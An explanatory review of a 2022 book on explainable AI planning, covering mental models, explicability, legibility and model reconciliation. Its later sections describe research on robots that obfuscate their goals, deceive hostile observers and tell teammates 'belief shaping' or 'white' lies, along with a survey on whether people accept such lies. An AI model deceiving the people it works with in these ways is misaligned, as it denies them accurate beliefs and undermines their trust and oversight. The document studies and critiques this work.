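# "Explainable Human-AI Interaction: A Planning Perspective", the 2022 book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati

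## What is the book about, and what does it mean by a mental model?

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2022), by Sarath Sreedharan, Anagha Kulkarni and Subbarao Kambhampati, is a research monograph on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The authors argue that the people who watch such a program or work beside it can understand what it does only if it has both a model of the task and a model of what those people believe about the task. They call the program a "robot" throughout, even when it has no body.

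Morgan and Claypool published the 164-page book on 24 January 2022 as number 50 in its Synthesis Lectures on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. In May 2024 the authors posted the full text on arXiv, a free preprint server. The book draws on about five years of work at the Yochan Lab, Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, much of it funded by US Navy, Air Force and Army research offices. The authors give part of the credit to Tathagata Chakraborti, who completed a doctorate under Kambhampati in 2018 and was first author of the 2017 paper behind the book's account of explanation.

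When the book came out, Sreedharan was a doctoral student at Arizona State. Kulkarni had finished a doctorate there in 2021 and become a research scientist at Invitae, a genetic-testing company. Sreedharan is now an assistant professor at Colorado State University, according to its *Current Computer Science Faculty and Staff*. Kambhampati is still a professor at Arizona State.

Much of the first chapter reuses text from *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2020), a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that set out the motive for the work. According to the address, the field's celebrated successes either took place far from people, like the Mars rovers, or pitted machines against them, like the chess program Deep Blue. Early researchers also worried that putting a person in the loop was a kind of cheating, since the person might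 be doing the intelligent part. Kambhampati thinks this neglect helps to explain why so many people fear AI, and argues that researchers are responsible for designing machines that get along with us. The book repeats the slogan of a 2016 conference on the theme, "why intentionally design a dystopian future and spend time being paranoid about it?"

Kambhampati made the same case to a general audience in the newspaper The Hill in February 2021. His column opens by contrasting Hollywood's sociable machines with AI research, which never made such machines a high priority. AI Foundation's *Will AI get Along With Us?* (2021) quotes this opening, and the book's preface reuses it. The case is limited as an argument about safety, because a machine that models people well can also manipulate them well, as the authors warn in the preface.

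### Surprise as the reason for explanation

The book starts from how people explain themselves to each other. It argues that we ask for an explanation when someone's behaviour doesn't match our beliefs about them, even if the behaviour isn't wrong. A toddler who played the best possible chess move, for example, would astonish us. The explanation needed therefore depends on what the listener believes, which is why a doctor explains the same diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague, and why people who have worked together for years can do so almost without words. To explain themselves in a comparable way, machines have to reason about what the listener expected.

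The authors offer this as a common observation and do not test it in the opening chapter. It is persuasive, but surprise is surely not the only reason to want an explanation. Someone who is refused a bank loan may want reasons even if they expected the refusal, and the authors list the ability to contest high-stakes decisions among their reasons for building explainable systems.

Most research on explainable machine learning deals with single classifications. A program labels a photograph, and the explanation highlights the pixels that most influenced the decision. This kind of pointing works because the program and the person have the same image, but it works poorly for a sequence of decisions. In the book's example, a traveller has to explain why they took an earlier flight than someone expected. To do that by pointing, the traveller would have to replay the relevant parts of the past,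 when a sentence would be enough. The audience is different too. The person who studies highlighted pixels is often a developer looking for faults, who will accept an explanation in the machine's own terms, but a bystander or a teammate usually won't.

### Planning models, and who holds them

A planning model is a formal description of a task. The book uses STRIPS, a standard format with five parts: the facts that can hold, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and a cost for each action. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

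In a simple planning problem, a robot fetches coffee. The problem has two facts, *coffee in kitchen* and *coffee on desk*, and one action, *deliver*, which costs 3. The action requires coffee in the kitchen, and it makes *coffee on desk* true and *coffee in kitchen* false. The coffee starts in the kitchen, and the goal is to have it on the desk. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. Here the plan is *deliver*, which costs 3 and is optimal because no cheaper plan reaches the goal.

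Now suppose that the office door is shut, that *deliver* requires an open door, and that the robot has a second action, *open door*, at a cost of 2. The robot's best plan is now *open door, deliver*, at a cost of 5. Someone at the desk who does not know that the robot needs an open door still expects the one-step plan, and will wonder why the robot is opening the door. That person's model of the task differs from the robot's by a single precondition. Since a planning model is a list of separate statements like this one, the difference between two models is also a list, and a robot can in principle correct one wrong belief without describing its whole model.

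With a person and a robot in the picture, there are four models to keep apart:

- The robot's model, $M^R$, is the planning model that the robot uses to choose its actions.
- The human's own model, $M^H$, describes the person's goals and abilities, and the person plans with it.
- The robot's estimate of the human's model, $\tilde{M}_r^H$, lets the robot anticipate what the person will do, so that it can help or at least keep out of the way.
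- The mental model, $M_h^R$, is the planning model that the person believes the robot has.

The robot cannot observe people's beliefs directly, so in practice it uses an estimate of the mental model, written $\tilde{M}_h^R$. Most of the book is about people who watch the robot rather than act alongside it, so the discussion focuses almost entirely on $M_h^R$.

The robot must be able to carry out any plan that is valid in its own model, $M^R$. The mental model, $M_h^R$, doesn't have to meet this requirement, because it only describes what someone expects, and people can expect the impossible. For example, the coffee drinker's one-step plan is valid in the mental model, but the robot cannot perform it. The robot therefore has to choose among plans that its own model allows, and use the mental model to judge how they will look to that person.

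In this framework, the robot reasons about the person's beliefs, but the person does not expect it to. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the book's most general formulation, makes this simplifying assumption to avoid a further layer of beliefs about beliefs. The paper also notes that the assumption leaves out observers who know the robot is trying to communicate, and who may therefore forgive an odd detour and read it as a signal.

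### Explicability, legibility and predictability

The book uses three measures of how understandable a robot's behaviour is. *Explicability* is how close the robot's plan is to one the person expects, given their mental model. *Legibility* is how much the robot's behaviour reduces the observer's uncertainty about its goal or model. *Predictability* is how much the steps taken so far narrow down the remaining steps. The book's predictability score is inversely proportional to the number of ways to complete the plan, so a first move that leaves one possible completion scores twice as high as a move that leaves two.

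A robot's behavior can be predictable without being explicable, though the two words sound almost interchangeable in ordinary English. A figure in the second chapter illustrates the difference with a robot that crosses a grid of cells and cannot go backwards. In one drawing, the robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit a wall on the direct route, so a longer route suits it better. The longer route is inexplicable because it is not optimal in the observer's model. But once the robot has set off along it, the route is predictable because there is only one way to finish.

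Another drawing shows the reverse case, routes that are explicable but not predictable. Several routes to the goal are optimal in the observer's model, so all of them are explicable. After the first step, one route leaves a single possible completion, but the others leave two, so the observer can't tell which will follow. The drawing for legibility has three possible goals. A route is not legible if its opening steps would suit all three, because the observer learns nothing from them about where the robot is going.

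All this depends on a way to determine which plans a person expects. When a robot moves through space, a designer can often assume that people expect a straight line. Tasks such as making coffee or searching a building have no such default, so the robot needs an explicit mental model. A common choice is to treat the optimal plans in the mental model as the expected ones. This assumes that the observer can find optimal plans in their head, which is reasonable on a small grid but much less so for a plan with dozens of steps. The book acknowledges that most work in the area assumes perfectly rational people, and it leaves better models of limited human reasoning to future research.

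When a robot's best plan would surprise someone, the robot can either follow that person's model or try to change it. In an example from Kambhampati's address, a robot searches a damaged building for injured people while a commander directs it from elsewhere. Both start with the same map, but the robot finds that debris blocks the shortest path. It can clear the debris and take the route the commander expects, which may take a lot of time or effort. Or it can take the route that is now best and tell the commander that the shortest path is blocked.

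The book describes two ways a robot can take a person's mental model into account. In *model-following*, the robot acts in line with the model as it stands, as in explicable and predictable behaviour. In *model-communication*, the robot changes the person's beliefs. Legible behaviour does this through action alone, while an explanation does it through explicit statements, a process called model reconciliation. A robot can also alternate between the two, correcting someone's expectations for a while and then acting on the corrected version.

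### One problem in place of three measures

At the end of the second chapter the authors fold the three measures into a single *generalised human-aware planning problem*, which they take from the 2021 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues. It treats the observer as a Bayesian reasoner, someone who starts with degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. The observer has a set of candidate models of the robot, a prior probability $P_h^0(M)$ for each, and a likelihood $P_\ell(M, \tau)$, which is how probable the behaviour $\tau$ would be if model $M$ were the true one. After the observer has seen some behaviour, Bayes' rule gives the revised belief:

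$$P(M \mid \tau) \propto P_\ell(M, \tau)\, P_h^0(M)$$

The robot then searches for behaviour that is possible in its own model and minimises a cost function, which encodes the intended effect on the observer's beliefs.

The observer's candidate models of the robot include a special one, $M^0$, which represents the possibility that none of the others is right. It gives every behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot were acting at random. Explicability, legibility and predictability are each special cases of this setup. For explicability, the observer has one ordinary model plus $M^0$, and the robot picks the plan that keeps belief in the ordinary model as high as possible. For legibility, $M^0$ has a prior of zero, the ordinary models differ in their goals, and the robot raises the probability of its true goal. For predictability, there is again one ordinary model and a zero prior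 on $M^0$, and the robot chooses opening steps that make its actual completion of the plan likely.

How well the Bayesian score matches the older definition of explicability depends on the likelihood. A common choice makes the probability of a plan proportional to $e^{-\beta C(\tau)}$, where $C(\tau)$ is the plan's cost in the mental model and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the observer expects low-cost plans. Explicability then falls as a plan's cost rises above that of the best plan, which agrees with a definition based on cost difference. But if the mental model also contains many better plans that the robot passed over, the Bayesian score drops further, while the cost difference stays the same. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that this further drop is right because the observer has more reason to be surprised.

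$M^0$ makes the biggest difference to legibility. In the 2021 paper's example, an office robot can move only down, left and right and never revisits a cell. It is delivering coffee, and a floor manager believes that it is delivering either coffee or mail. Under the older definition, the robot can signal "coffee" with an absurdly long detour, provided that the detour would make even less sense for mail. Suppose, for illustration, that the detour has a probability of 0.001 if the goal is coffee and 0.00001 if it is mail. With equal priors and no $M^0$, the manager ends up 99% sure of coffee. If $M^0$ instead has a prior of 10%, coffee and mail split the rest equally, and the detour has a probability of 0.01 under $M^0$, the manager's belief in coffee is only about 31%, and the belief in $M^0$, that something is wrong with the robot, is about 69%.

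This seems to me a real correction to the earlier work and not just tidier notation.

Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible. The older definitions could not capture this because each assumed that the other problem did not arise. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, already argued for a similar revised model and motivated it with a user study. The formulation covers only single encounters. $M^0$ represents the manager's loss of belief in their old model of the robot, but not the new model they will form instead, which a robot that works with the same people for months would need to know.

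## Should a machine do what people expect, or explain why it does not?

The simplest way for a robot to avoid surprising people is to do what they expect. Sreedharan and colleagues call this explicable planning. They score a plan $\pi$ by its distance from the nearest plan that the person expects:

$$E(\pi, M_h^R) \propto \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_h} -D(\pi, \pi', M_h^R)$$

Here $\Pi_h$ is the set of expected plans and $D$ measures the distance between plans. The minus sign gives closer plans a higher score, and the maximum means that a plan scores well if it is close to any one of the expected plans.

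A designer can measure the distance between two plans in several ways. One is the difference in cost. In the coffee example, the robot's *open door, deliver* costs 2 more than the expected *deliver*. Another is the share of actions that appear in only one of the plans, which here is one out of two, or 0.5. Other measures compare the situations that the plans pass through, or how one action sets up the next. Nobody knows in advance which measure matches how odd a plan seems to people, so the book suggests collecting their ratings and fitting a combination of the measures to them.

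An explicable planner looks for the plan that the robot can carry out with the lowest sum of cost and a penalty. The penalty grows with the plan's distance from what the person expects.

This makes the search harder than ordinary planning. A planner that only minimises cost can drop a partial plan once its cost is too high, because further actions never lower it. But further actions can make a plan either more or less surprising. In the book's example, a self-driving car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense, but the third makes the plan surprising. A plan that starts oddly may also end up closer to what people expect than one that starts well. The first complete plan that the search finds may therefore not be the least surprising. The book's method, *reconciliation search*, sets a maximum cost and keeps searching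 until it has found all the valid plans within that limit.

### Changing the room instead of the plan

Sometimes the robot can't do anything that people expect. In another of the book's examples, a restaurant robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between two tables, but it can't get through and has to go around them. The book's proposed solution is to change the room by putting barriers across the closed passages. Customers would then see that the direct way is shut and expect the longer route.

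A program could choose any combination of six possible barriers, which gave it 64 options. It assigned a weight of 1 to the customers' surprise, 30 to the cost of the barriers and 0.25 to the cost of the robot's route. For a single visit, it chose no barriers, whether the robot always served the same booth or served either booth with equal probability. For ten visits, it chose two barriers that made the robot's route completely explicable.

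Ten visits don't cause ten times the surprise, because customers get used to the robot. The authors model this with a discount of 0.9 per visit:

$$1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{9} = \frac{1 - 0.9^{10}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 6.5$$

Ten visits therefore count as about six and a half first visits. The robot takes the same route with or without the barriers, so over ten visits they are worth adding if the weighted surprise of a first visit exceeds about 15% of their weighted cost. The authors chose the weights themselves and no customers took part, so the example illustrates the trade-off but is not a basis for deciding what a restaurant should build.

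The barriers change what customers believe without changing the robot's behaviour. An explanation can do the same, often in a single sentence.

### Explaining by correcting beliefs

In the book's fifth chapter, the robot keeps its best plan and corrects the person's model instead. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced this method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They objected that earlier planners justified their plans in terms of their own models, a "soliloquy" that only an expert could follow.

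A model reconciliation problem consists of the robot's model, the mental model, and a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in the robot's model. An explanation is a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$, all of them true in the robot's model, that makes the plan optimal in the person's corrected model too:

$$C(\pi^*, M_h^R + \mathcal{E}) = C^*_{M_h^R + \mathcal{E}}$$

The left side is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and the right side is the cost of the best plan in that model. When the two are equal, the person can't point to a lower-cost alternative. This is a stricter test than showing that the plan works, because someone who accepts that a detour will reach the goal can still ask why the robot didn't take the shorter route.

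The book's main example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. The *tuck* action does both, since the arm comes to rest on the base. The robot's best plan for carrying a block to another place is *pick up, tuck, move, put down*. The person doesn't know about these requirements and expects *pick up, move, put down*.

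The two models differ in three statements:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot needs to communicate only the first. Once the person knows that the robot must tuck its arm to move, the three-step plan no longer works in their model, and the robot's four-step plan is the shortest one that works.

However, this explanation can stop justifying the plan if the person learns more. Suppose they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still don't know that tucking lowers it. They will then expect a separate *crouch* action, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Giving the second and third statements together avoids this problem, because they justify the plan on their own and it stays optimal if the person later learns the first. The book calls an explanation with this property *monotonic*.

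The book compares four types of explanation. An explanation is *complete* if it makes the plan optimal in the person's model.

| Type | What the robot communicates | Complete? | Safe against later corrections? | Size for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference in the actions that the plan uses | Not always | Not always | 3 |
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | Yes | Yes | 3 |
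| Minimally complete (MCE) | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | Yes | Not always | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that make it optimal and keep it so | Yes | Yes | 2 |

A plan patch can fail when the mistaken belief concerns something the robot doesn't do. If a commander wrongly thinks a shortcut is open, a full account of the robot's own route won't include the shortcut. A model patch avoids this problem, but a large model could make the relevant correction hard to find among hundreds of others. A minimally complete explanation (MCE) is never longer than a minimally monotonic explanation, but it isn't always part of one, as the Fetch example shows.

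To find an MCE, the authors use A*, a standard search method that examines the cheapest candidates first. The candidates here are possible versions of the person's model, and the cost of each is the number of corrections needed to reach it:

1. Write both models as sets of separate statements, and start from the mental model with no corrections.
2. Take the candidate with the fewest corrections and find the cost of the best plan in it.
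3. If the robot's plan costs the same, stop. The corrections made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise, create new candidates by making one more correction, which either adds a statement from the robot's model or removes one that the robot's model lacks. Skip any model that the search has already examined.
5. Return to step 2.

Because the search tries smaller sets of corrections first, the first explanation it finds is as short as possible. With Fetch, it rejects the original mental model and then has to check at most the three models with a single correction. But $n$ differences give up to $2^n$ models, and the program must solve a planning problem for each. To save time, the search can first try corrections to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person currently expects. It can also replace the test for optimality with quicker checks, such as whether every action in the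 plan serves a purpose, but the explanation may then be incomplete.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unmentioned.

### How people gave and received explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) followed up the 2017 paper by testing these ideas in a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot inside a damaged building had an accurate map, and a human commander outside had an old one.

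In the first study, participants played the robot. Each explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. The researchers asked 12 participants to show that the route was correct and optimal, and asked another 10 to do so with as little information as possible. The first group mostly pointed out every difference between the maps, while the second mostly produced MCEs. Sreedharan and colleagues take this as a sign that people naturally give explanations like the ones in the book. That is a generous reading of the MCE result, because people favoured short explanations only when the instructions asked for them. However, the maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so the first group had little reason to be brief.

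In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. When a route was optimal for the robot, the explanation was a plan patch, a model patch or an MCE, chosen at random. Participants who asked for explanations overwhelmingly gave the right answer. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

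The result is weaker than it sounds. After a model patch or an MCE, the right answer was always "optimal", so a participant who always believed the robot would have scored perfectly. The plan patches were a better test, because on some maps they could not prove that the route was optimal, and participants usually noticed. But the researchers did not compare these answers with those of people who judged the same routes without an explanation. The robot also never proposed a route that it could not follow, so participants had no reason to lose trust in it. The paper's counts are unreliable too. It gives the number of maps on which a plan patch fell short as both four and five, and it reports 382 cases that required explanations, although 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324.

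*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still cites map-based studies by Chakraborti's group as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans to people.

### Do people reason well enough for this to work?

Model reconciliation assumes that people who have the right facts will work out the right plan. The 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly assumes that the person can plan as well as the machine. But someone could have every relevant fact about an airline schedule and still be unable to tell whether it was a good one.

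The user studies contain signs of this problem even on small maps. When the robot's route was already optimal on the commander's own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, though the robot had no corrections to give. Chakraborti and colleagues put this down partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the mental effort of checking a route. In the first study, some of the people giving explanations corrected the map and also compared the route's cost with that of alternatives, which a listener who could plan perfectly would not need.

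*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes people who are misinformed from people who have the right information but fail to choose the best action. Corrections help the first group but do little for the second. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (2020), a survey from the same circle of researchers as the book, treats help with reasoning as a separate task. It describes later methods that let people ask about specific alternatives or explain a plan in a simplified version of the model. It also notes that people value some corrections more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent, so the number of corrections is only a rough guide to how good an explanation is.

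*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) starts from the person's question instead of their model. If someone asks why the robot didn't use a certain corridor, the planner makes a new plan that must use it, and the person can compare the two plans. The planner does the reasoning that model reconciliation leaves to the listener. But the person has to know what to ask, and may never mention the mistaken belief that caused the confusion.

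The mathematical guarantee behind an MCE applies only to an ideal listener, and the user studies support it for real people only when the planning is easy.

### Choosing a plan and an explanation together

So far the robot has either changed its plan or explained it. In balanced planning it can do some of each. The book's seventh chapter gives every combination of a plan and an explanation a single cost:

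$$C(\mathcal{E}, \pi) = \alpha\, C(\pi) + \beta\, C(\mathcal{E}) + \gamma\, C_{IE}(\pi, M_h^R + \mathcal{E})$$

The first term is the cost of the plan. The second is the cost of the explanation, which ideally covers both the robot's effort to communicate it and the person's effort to understand it. The third is a penalty for any surprise that remains after the explanation. The designer sets the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

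In the book's search-and-rescue example, a robot has to travel from point P1 to point P17 in a damaged building. The commander expects it to go through P16, but the path from P16 to P17 is blocked. (A later passage contradicts this by describing the path as clear.) The robot's best route uses the path from P2 to P3, which the commander wrongly believes is blocked by fire. A third route, which both know about, goes through rubble that the robot can clear with some effort.

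The following numbers are illustrative, not from the book. The commander's expected route costs 8, the robot's best route costs 10, and the rubble route costs 13. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, and $\gamma$ is 2. The surprise is the difference in cost between the robot's route and the best route in the commander's model, after any corrections.

| Route and explanation | Route cost | Surprise penalty | Total at 1 per correction | Total at 5 | Total at 12 |
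|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route, both corrections | 10 | 0 | **12** | 20 | 34 |
| Best route, "P2 to P3 is clear" | 10 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 26 |
| Rubble route, "P16 to P17 is blocked" | 13 | 0 | 14 | **18** | 25 |
| Rubble route, no explanation | 13 | 10 | 23 | 23 | **23** |

When the penalty for each correction is 1, the robot should take its best route and explain it fully. At 5, it should clear the rubble and tell the commander only that the expected route is blocked. The commander still thinks there is a fire between P2 and P3, so the rubble route now looks like the best one. At 12, the robot should clear the rubble and say nothing, even though the commander will be surprised. The choice changes when the penalty passes 3, and again when it passes 10.

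*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) presented an earlier version of the method that did not allow the last option. This version required the plan to be optimal in the person's corrected model, and traded the number of corrections against the extra cost of the plan. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has just learned new manoeuvres through a software update. It could reveal them a few at a time and otherwise behave as before, to avoid alarming its user.

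In the 2018 user study, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Balanced plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. Balancing shortened the explanations, but participants asked for them about as often as they did for optimal plans, since both kinds of plan looked wrong on the old map.

The book also describes how to turn the whole problem into ordinary planning. The planner keeps two versions of every fact, one for how things are and one for what the person believes, and treats each correction as an action with its own cost. The resulting plan can mix explanations with physical actions and make use of what people see for themselves. Someone who watches the robot open a door can conclude that the door was unlocked, so the robot doesn't need to mention it. Some participants in the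 first user study likewise left out corrections that their teammate could infer from watching the robot.

A weakness of the cost formula is that it counts surprise at the current plan but not the harm that a false belief might do later. In the middle case above, the commander is satisfied with the rubble route but still believes that fire blocks the path from P2 to P3. If the commander then sends a rescue team the long way round, the robot's calculation will not have included that detour.

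## How can a machine reveal or hide its goal, and may it lie?

A robot can also change what people believe without telling them anything. Messages take time, may arrive late and need a working channel, so it helps if the robot's actions alone make its goal clear. The book's fourth chapter is about this legible behaviour, and its ninth uses the same mathematics for a robot that has to keep its goal secret.

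The idea of legible behaviour comes from research on robot motion. In 2013 the roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues described how a robot could move so that someone watching would judge its real goal to be the most likely of several. Their observer sees the movement as it happens, while the book's observer sees only part of what the robot does and interprets it after the robot has finished.

### What a partly sighted observer can infer

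The observer knows the robot's planning model and a list of goals that it might have, but not which of them is the real one. Each step the robot takes produces an observation, and different steps can produce the same observation. The observer therefore keeps a set of all the states that the world might be in, which the book calls a belief state. After each new observation $o_{i+1}$, the set $b_i$ changes as follows:

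$$b_{i+1} = \{\, s' : s' = \delta(s, a) \text{ for some } s \in b_i \text{ and some action } a, \text{ with } O(a, s') = o_{i+1} \,\}$$

Here $\delta(s, a)$ is the state reached by taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $O$ gives the observation from a step. The observer takes every state that was possible before, works out where each available action would have led, and keeps the resulting states that fit the latest observation.

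At the end of the plan, a candidate goal is still possible if it holds in at least one of the observer's remaining states. A plan is *j-legible* if it achieves the robot's true goal and leaves at most $j$ candidates possible, so a 1-legible plan reveals the goal completely.

In the book's main example, a robot manages a port and a human supervisor receives partial reports. The supervisor knows what the port held at the start. When the robot loads a crate onto the ship, the supervisor learns that it loaded something, but not which crate. When new cargo arrives, the supervisor learns only that there is more cargo. The robot has to load a sensitive red crate and take in new cargo, in either order.

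To simplify the example, suppose the port holds only the red crate at first, and the new cargo may be a blue crate, a green crate or both.

| Order | After the first report | After the second report | Crates that may be on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load, then take in cargo | The red crate is on the ship | The red crate is on the ship, with unknown new cargo in the port | Red |
| Take in cargo, then load | The port holds the red crate and blue, green or both | One crate is on the ship and the rest are in the port | Red, blue or green |

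The two orders cost the same and have the same effect on the port. But the first tells the supervisor which crate is on the ship, and the second leaves three possibilities. (If the port held several crates at the start, loading first would reveal the red one only if the supervisor also knew something about what was left, as the book assumes.)

The supervisor learns all this only after the ship is loaded. That is early enough for keeping a record, but a teammate who wants to help needs to know the goal sooner, which Dragan's legible motion makes possible.

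### Hiding a goal or a plan

A robot with a hostile observer needs to hide its goal instead. A plan is *k-ambiguous* if it achieves the true goal and leaves the observer with at least $k$ candidate goals, so the second order in the port is 3-ambiguous. The definition for revealing a goal is the same, except that it has "at most" in place of "at least".

A similar pair of definitions covers an observer who already knows the goal but not how the robot is reaching it. Both definitions use the distances between plans from the chapter on explicable planning.

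| | To reveal | To hide |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | *j-legible*: at most $j$ candidate goals remain | *k-ambiguous*: at least $k$ candidate goals remain |
| The plan | *m-similar*: at least $m$ plans fit the observations, and no two are more than $d$ apart | *ℓ-diverse*: at least $\ell$ plans fit the observations, and every two are at least $d$ apart |

For example, a robot at a disaster site has to fetch one of two medical kits and treat a victim. The observer can count its steps but can't see exactly where it is. If the robot fetches the first kit, only two similar paths fit the count, so the observer can guess most of what it did, whereas many different paths fit if it fetches the second.

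Oddly, a plan that the observer can identify with certainty does not count as legible, because the definition of an m-similar plan requires $m$ to be at least 2. A definition with only an upper limit on the distance would avoid this.

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) introduced the four definitions. It reports tests on three standard planning problems and a demonstration of the two definitions that concern goals, using a Fetch robot in a cooking task. A later survey from the same laboratory, *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022), also groups revealing and hiding together, as implicit communication that updates the person's model of the machine.

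The book offers a guarantee that even an observer with unlimited computing power can identify a hidden goal with a probability of at most $1/k$. The guarantee requires a more secure version of the method, because otherwise an observer who can rerun the robot's program may learn more. It also requires the goals to be equally likely at the outset, a condition the book states for the case of two observers but not for this one. The belief state records what is possible but not how likely it is. If 90% of sensitive shipments from the port are red crates, an observer who guesses "red" will usually be right, however many crates remain possible.

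Assuming that the observer reasons perfectly is cautious when the robot is hiding something, since a weaker reasoner with the same information can't infer more. The assumption is optimistic when the robot is trying to be legible, because a real supervisor may miss an inference that the robot's plan depends on.

Obfuscation in this sense never forces a false belief on the observer, because the true state always fits the observations and so remains among the states the observer considers possible. Deception goes further by making a decoy goal look more likely than the real one. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati note that this is hard to keep up against an observer who can see everything, because the robot must eventually head for its real goal.

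### A friend and an enemy watching at once

A footballer may feint to fool an opponent while signalling to a teammate. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) extended the framework to this situation, and the book illustrates it with a delivery truck. Factories A and B each have two packages, and the truck will deliver two of the four. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but a hostile observer can't tell the packages apart.

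There are six possible pairs. If the truck takes both packages from factory A, the friend knows which pair it has, while the enemy still has six to choose from. A plan's score is the number of candidate goals the enemy is left with minus the number the friend is left with, divided by the total number of candidates minus one. This plan scores $(6-1)/5 = 1$, the maximum. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend is left with four pairs and the score falls to $(6-4)/5 = 0.4$.

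The definition fixes the true goal in advance, but in the example the two loads contain different packages, so the truck is partly choosing its goal as well as how much to reveal about it.

The method depends on the friend having better information than the enemy. If both start with the same knowledge and see the same things, they end up with the same candidate goals, and every plan scores zero. When their information overlaps, the robot may have to leave its friend less certain of its goal to hide that goal from its enemy.

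### How an explanation becomes a lie

Model reconciliation can produce lies if the robot's corrections don't have to be true. The robot can then use the same search to find any set of statements that makes its plan seem best. Sreedharan and colleagues mainly use "lie" for cases where the robot communicates something it knows to be false.

The book describes two situations in which a lie might help a team. In *belief shaping*, the robot gives a teammate false information to get them to do what it has calculated to be best. In a *white lie*, the robot gives a simpler, untrue explanation because the true one would take too long to give or understand. Suppose a rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages. A teammate with the old map would need to hear about all of them before the route made sense. The rescuer could instead say that one door is blocked, which is false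 but enough to justify the route.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that telling the truth may be easier to compute. If the models can contain 50 possible statements and differ in 5, an honest search has at most $2^5 = 32$ versions of the person's model to consider, while an unrestricted search has $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion. But this gives little protection against lying, because a search that tries short messages first could find a one-sentence lie long before trying them all.

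They also warn that the robot may be wrong about what is good for the team. A sensor may be faulty, the situation may have changed, or the calculation may have left something out. If things go badly, people may judge the robot more harshly for choosing to lie than they would for an honest mistake. The authors cite no experiment for this, and call for better ways to model people's trust.

Lying by omission is harder to define. In the sixth chapter, a robot that is unsure what the commander believes can ask questions first and then explain only what is necessary. In one example, it asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. The commander does, and this is enough to make the robot's plan look optimal, so the robot says nothing more. The authors concede that using gaps in a person's knowledge to shorten an explanation could count as lying by omission. By that standard,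 many minimally complete explanations could count too, because they leave uncorrected any false belief that doesn't affect the current plan.

In the ninth chapter, they also use the term for lies that remove statements from the person's model. This differs from staying silent about a false belief, because a robot that persuades someone to give up a true belief has misled them, and most people would call that an ordinary lie.

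### Would people accept such lies?

The book reports that lay users seem open to a robot that lies, as long as the lie is guaranteed to benefit the team. The evidence, from Chakraborti and Kambhampati's 2019 study *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, is more mixed than the book's summary suggests.

They recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. In one group, 49 participants had a human teammate. In another, 50 judged how a robot treated its human teammate. The remaining 48 had a robot as their teammate. All of them rated seven statements on a five-point scale from disagreement to agreement, covering three scenarios:

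- **Belief shaping:** one teammate falsely reports that an area is clear, to steer the other towards a different part of the building.
- **White lie:** one teammate falsely blames a single blocked door for a roundabout route.
- **Blocked path:** one teammate needs to get through a locked door but has no key. They block the other's path so that the other has to open that door, at the price of a longer route.

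Participants were split between approving and disapproving of belief shaping, and it made little difference whether the teammate was a robot or would later find out. They were more willing to accept the white lie, especially when it was told to a robot, which about 60% approved of. If the teammate was likely to find out, approval disappeared unless that teammate was a robot. About 60% also approved of blocking a robot's path, but participants were ambivalent about blocking a person's.

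Across all the scenarios, the answers about a person deceiving a person and a robot deceiving a person were almost identical. Support was about ten percentage points higher when a person deceived a robot. The book's summary leaves out this difference, even though robot design depends on whether a robot may deceive a person, and the most favourable group was judging the reverse. Nobody in the study took the part of someone deceived by a robot.

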